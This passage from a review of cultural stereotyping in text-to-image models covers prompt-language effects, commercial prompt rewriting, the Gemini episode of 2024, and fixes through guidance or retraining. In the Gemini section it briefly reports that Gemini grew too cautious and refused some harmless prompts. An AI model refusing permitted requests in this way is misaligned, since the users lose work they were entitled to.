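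Take a Finnish prompt for a German person. Let $e$ be the embedding of the resulting picture, $m$ the average embedding of all pictures of Germans, and $l$ the average for all pictures made from Finnish prompts. The score is

$$\text{SoS} = \cos(m, e) - \cos(l, e)$$

A negative score means the picture looks more like the usual result of a Finnish prompt than like the usual picture of a German. Six of the seven models had negative averages, with SDXL lowest at −0.048. The exception was AltDiffusion, a multilingual model, but even its pictures followed the prompt's language for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its developers hadn't trained it on.

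The main finding is that all models but one show a strong surface tendency in at least two languages. This is less informative than it sounds, because the researchers define "strong" as falling in the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so about a quarter must count as strong however small the effect is. The comparison with human judgement is more convincing. Three annotators said which culture each of 450 pictures seemed to show, and when the score indicated that language had the stronger influence, they agreed with it 94.8% of the time.

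The researchers found the same effect when they repeated the test with houses in seven languages, and the scores had a correlation of 0.88 with those for people. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the language's influence grew stronger in the later layers of the text encoder. Together with the results with look-alike letters, this suggests that the encoder can identify a language without representing what the sentence means. A Finnish user who asks for a Brazilian may get a snowy forest because the main information the denoising network receives is that the prompt is in Finnish.

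### How commercial systems rewrite prompts

Stable Diffusion passes the user's words to its text encoders unchanged. Many commercial systems first have a language model rewrite the prompt, a step called prompt revision. Users usually can't turn it off, and on the companies' websites they can't see the new text. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) measured what prompt revision adds. They tested DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, all of which return the rewritten prompt to software developers.

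Their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts with 280 short English prompts, such as "a living room", on 14 subjects ranging from housing and work to politics and religion. The researchers had native speakers check translations into 14 more languages, and added a country or region to each prompt, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. With 31 pairings of a language and a place, plus the original prompts, the total is 280 × 31 + 280 = 8,960 prompts.

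Automatic prompt rewriting often adds local landmarks, animals or weather. DALL-E 3's rewriting placed an Australian opposition politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in a eucalyptus tree. It turned an Egyptian doing sports into a runner along the Nile, with pyramids in the background. GPT-Image's rewriting put a Finnish lawyer on a street of snow-dusted buildings.

Urman and colleagues use two scores to measure this. The first, markedness, compares the rewritten prompt for a country with the rewritten English prompt that names no country. If $e_c$ and $e_\varnothing$ are the embeddings of these two texts, then

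$$\text{markedness} = 1 - \cos(e_\varnothing, e_c)$$

If the rewritten versions of "a lawyer" and "a lawyer in Finland" have a cosine similarity of 0.53, their markedness is 0.47, which is the average for Finnish prompts about Finland in DALL-E 3. The United States had the lowest average markedness in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by Britain.

Some of this gap may come from the prompt's language rather than the country it names. An American prompt differs from the baseline only in naming a country, while a Finnish one also starts in another language. GPT-Image left about half of its rewritten prompts in languages other than English, so the researchers translated them into English, which could add further differences.

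The second score, flattening, measures whether the same few words keep appearing whatever the subject. The researchers collected the words that the rewriting had inserted for each country and identified those much more common there than elsewhere. Prevalence is the share of the inserted vocabulary that is distinctive in this way. Spread is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the ten most distinctive words. The score is their average:

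$$\text{flattening} = \frac{\text{prevalence} + \text{spread}}{2}$$

Suppose 18% of the words inserted for Switzerland are distinctive, and 90% of the Swiss prompts contain "alps", "chalet", "snow" or another of the top ten words. The score is then (0.18 + 0.90)/2 = 0.54. All the actual Swiss scores were above 0.48. Swedish-language prompts about Finland reached 0.55 in GPT-Image. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

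Rich countries therefore get some of the narrowest descriptions. The score measures how distinctive and widespread the words are, not how insulting they are. Adding snow to every Finnish prompt, for example, would be less insulting than adding mud. Imagen's ten most distinctive words for Cameroon include "mud", "plantain" and "mango". GPT-Image's list includes "loincloth", though this may be a mistranslation of the French *pagne*, a printed cloth that people wrap around themselves. Cameroon is the only sub-Saharan African country in the benchmark, so the study doesn't test what rewriting does to "Ethiopian" or "Nigerian".

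### Original and rewritten prompts in the same model

Stereotyped words in a prompt don't prove that the rewriting is responsible for the stereotypes in the picture, because the image model might have drawn them anyway. To find out, Urman and colleagues gave the original English prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to SDXL Lightning, a fast version of SDXL, and to FLUX.2. Neither has a rewriting step. All other settings stayed the same. A vision-language model then described every picture, and the researchers calculated the two scores from the descriptions. These are the changes when the rewritten prompts replaced the originals:

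| Country | Median markedness, SDXL Lightning | Flattening, SDXL Lightning | Median markedness, FLUX.2 | Flattening, FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.691 to 0.707 | +22.5% | 0.583 to 0.660 | +9.2% |
| Britain | 0.647 to 0.708 | +33.7% | 0.588 to 0.698 | +51.5% |
| India | 0.775 to 0.780 | +3.6% | 0.692 to 0.743 | +2.0% |
| United States | 0.601 to 0.647 | +6.6% | 0.529 to 0.627 | +1.2% |

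Every score rose, although the rise in markedness for India in SDXL Lightning could be due to chance. But markedness isn't a good measure of stereotyping here, because rewriting adds detail of all kinds, and any added detail can move a picture away from the baseline. In FLUX.2, the typical increase in markedness after rewriting a prompt was largest for the United States, the country with the fewest distinctive words.

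The individual words in the picture descriptions are stronger evidence. The descriptions mentioned a Union Jack in about 12% of FLUX.2's British pictures with the original prompts and about 40% with the rewritten ones. Mentions of rain rose from none to 9% of the British pictures, and mentions of deserts from none to 14% of the Australian ones. A competent model draws a flag when its prompt includes one, but FLUX.2 would have drawn far fewer flags from the user's own words.

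India was a partial exception because the image models already produced stereotypes without rewriting. FLUX.2 drew bindis and dhotis (traditional men's garments) from the original prompts, and rewriting added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (decorative floor patterns). Rewriting also seems to have replaced some signs of poverty with festival imagery. Unpaved ground appeared in the descriptions of 6.7% of SDXL Lightning's Indian pictures with the original prompts, but in none with the rewritten ones.

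Urman and colleagues attribute India's small rise in flattening to a score that was already near the ceiling, but their own figures don't support this, since India reached 1.03 in FLUX.2 while Britain reached 1.29. An average of two shares can't exceed 1, so for this test they apparently added prevalence and spread without dividing by two. That doesn't affect the percentages in the table, but these scores aren't comparable with those for the text.

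All four countries in this test use English. The researchers later added Switzerland to separate the effect of translation from that of rewriting. Translation alone brought in unrelated things such as billboards and shrines, while rewriting an English prompt brought in lederhosen and fondue. The Swiss case suggests that the result isn't limited to English-speaking countries, though one more country isn't enough to generalise from.

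In the three commercial systems, on average, 33% to 46% of the most distinctive things in a country's pictures were also among the most distinctive words in its rewritten prompts. The rest must have come from the image model or from less distinctive words in the text. Rewriting therefore adds to the other sources of stereotypes in these systems. It can't explain the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 2.1, because researchers who run those models themselves give them the prompt directly.

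### Gemini in February 2024

Automatic additions can also make people more varied. When the prompt was "a family", DALL-E 3's rewriting specified an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. Added variety can also cause errors. Google's Gemini app drew racially diverse groups when users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and included non-white people among the Founding Fathers of the United States, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024).

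Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. He said the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that Gemini had also become too cautious over time and refused some harmless prompts.

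Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning rewrote prompts or changed the model, so the episode isn't direct evidence about prompt revision. But the error was the opposite of the one in WORLDVIEW. Gemini added variety to groups whose make-up is historically documented, whereas the rewriting that Urman and colleagues studied reduces whole countries to a few landmarks and customs. Both systems made the same kind of addition even where it didn't suit the subject.

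Raghavan proposes that a request for football players should produce a range of people, while a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce what it describes. This rule is sensible for people but harder to apply to "a house in Nigeria", where the user has named a specific country but accurate results would still range from village houses to city apartments.

### Steering the model towards variety

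Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, add variety during denoising, without changing the prompt or retraining the model. They measure variety with the Vendi score, $V$, which Basu's team also used for LAION's pictures. Their method makes the pictures one after another and keeps the finished ones, $X_f$, in memory. It also uses a few real photographs of the object, $X_r$. At regular intervals, it estimates what the current picture will look like when finished, $\hat{x}_0$, and steers it with

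$$\nabla_x \log p(x_t \mid y) + \alpha \nabla_x V(\hat{x}_0, X_f) - \beta \nabla_x V(\hat{x}_0, X_r)$$

The first term steers the picture toward the prompt $y$. The second pushes it away from pictures the model has already made, and the third keeps it close to the real photographs. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the second and third terms.

The researchers used prompts such as "car in Africa" and compared the results with photographs from GeoDE. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and higher is better for every measure:

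| Method | F1, average | F1, worst region | Precision | Recall | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.413 | 0.337 | 0.242 |
| Prompts paraphrased by a language model | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.338 | 0.449 | 0.231 |
| Steering away from the region's name | 0.420 | 0.401 | 0.459 | 0.391 | 0.245 |
| Vendi guidance without photographs | 0.399 | 0.356 | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.180 |
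| Vendi guidance with photographs | 0.455 | 0.444 | 0.424 | 0.493 | 0.254 |

Increasing variety without photographs raised recall but lowered precision and the match with the prompt, and some pictures had unrealistic shapes and colours or looked like old film. With two photographs per object, the method improved all the averages. Cars and cooking pots in Africa also looked less dilapidated, although the researchers based this on inspecting examples rather than on a count.

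Using the photographs without the push for variety raised the average F1 to 0.446, achieving about 90% of the full gain. The method may be pulling the pictures towards the plain, close-up style of GeoDE, which supplied both the guiding photographs and the separate ones used for scoring. It can't mainly be teaching the model what Africa looks like, because photographs from the region in question were hardly better than photographs from anywhere in the world. When Dollar Street supplied both sets of photographs, the average F1 rose less, from 0.448 to 0.497.

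Steering away from the region's name came second on GeoDE, which fits the result for "European bag". Pictures of a bag in Africa became more like real ones when the word "Africa" had less influence on the image. Both remedies reduce the exaggeration, but neither adds the information about African places that the model lacks.

### Retraining on pictures that residents choose

Retraining on new pictures can supply some of that knowledge. Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024), in *SCoFT*, asked people who had lived in China, Korea, India, Mexico or Nigeria for at least five years to choose and caption pictures of their country. Each country had at least five contributors and 150 to 200 pictures, of modern as well as traditional subjects. The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion further, using these pictures as good examples and the original model's attempts at the same scenes as bad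 ones. They matched the layouts so that the main difference was how the country looked.

Fifty-one people from the five countries ranked pictures from the original model and three retrained versions from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The average rank improved from 2.98 to 1.91 for avoiding stereotypes and from 3.07 to 1.78 for avoiding offence. People preferred the new pictures, but the rankings don't show whether those pictures were free of stereotypes.

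The retrained model did slightly worse on automatic measures. The CLIP score for how well the pictures matched the prompt fell from 0.813 to 0.799, and the distance from a general collection of photographs rose by about 10%. The lower CLIP score may not mean that the pictures matched the prompts less well, because participants thought the retrained model's pictures matched the descriptions better. Hall and colleagues had also found that CLIP gives high scores to stereotyped pictures. A more serious risk is that a model trained on so few pictures will copy them. The researchers added a penalty for copying, which reduced it and made the pictures more varied.

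Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, make the strength of the retraining adjustable. They retrain Stable Diffusion 1.5 for one country and subtract the old weights $\theta_0$ from the new ones to get a "cultural vector" $\tau$. They then add back only part of it:

$$\hat{\theta} = \theta_0 + \alpha\tau$$

The model is the original one at $\alpha = 0$ and the fully retrained one at $\alpha = 1$. A higher value can make a picture fit the country better, but it can also exaggerate local features or add things that don't belong. One of their examples of exaggeration is a handshake in Iran with a mosque in the background. They mostly used $\alpha = 0.7$.

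With 100 generated training pictures per country, the average score for cultural faithfulness rose from 3.75 to 4.46 out of 5 on a benchmark of everyday activities, but only from 4.26 to 4.39 on a second benchmark. The score combines how well a picture fits the culture with how little it exaggerates or invents. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the ratings, and at least some of the training pictures probably came from OpenAI's image generators, so the ratings could have favoured a familiar style. Training on pictures from systems that rewrite prompts may also lead the new model to reproduce the landmarks and costumes.

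Malakouti and colleagues changed only the denoising network, while Struppek and colleagues changed only the text encoder. Each change altered the culture shown in the pictures, so neither component alone determines it.

Covering many countries at once is harder. When Malakouti and colleagues averaged the vectors of several countries, the changes interfered with one another and the pictures became less faithful to each country. For a country with no training pictures, existing ways of combining the vectors did worse than the original model. They got better results by giving more weight to countries whose written descriptions of clothes, objects and scenes were similar to that country's. People from 11 countries ranked pictures from the weighted method, the same method without weighting, and the original model. The weighted method came first in 10 of the 11 countries.

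Other recent work has not yet shown an effect on pictures generated from prompts with nationality words. *FairFlow* (2026) reduces stereotypes in newer transformer-based models without retraining them, but its tests use occupations. In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) trained a small model to judge which of two pictures fits a culture better. Its choices matched people's 83.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o. These figures exclude the pairs with the closest human ratings. Developers could use the model's scores to train an image generator, but Chang and Chen tested only the judging model.
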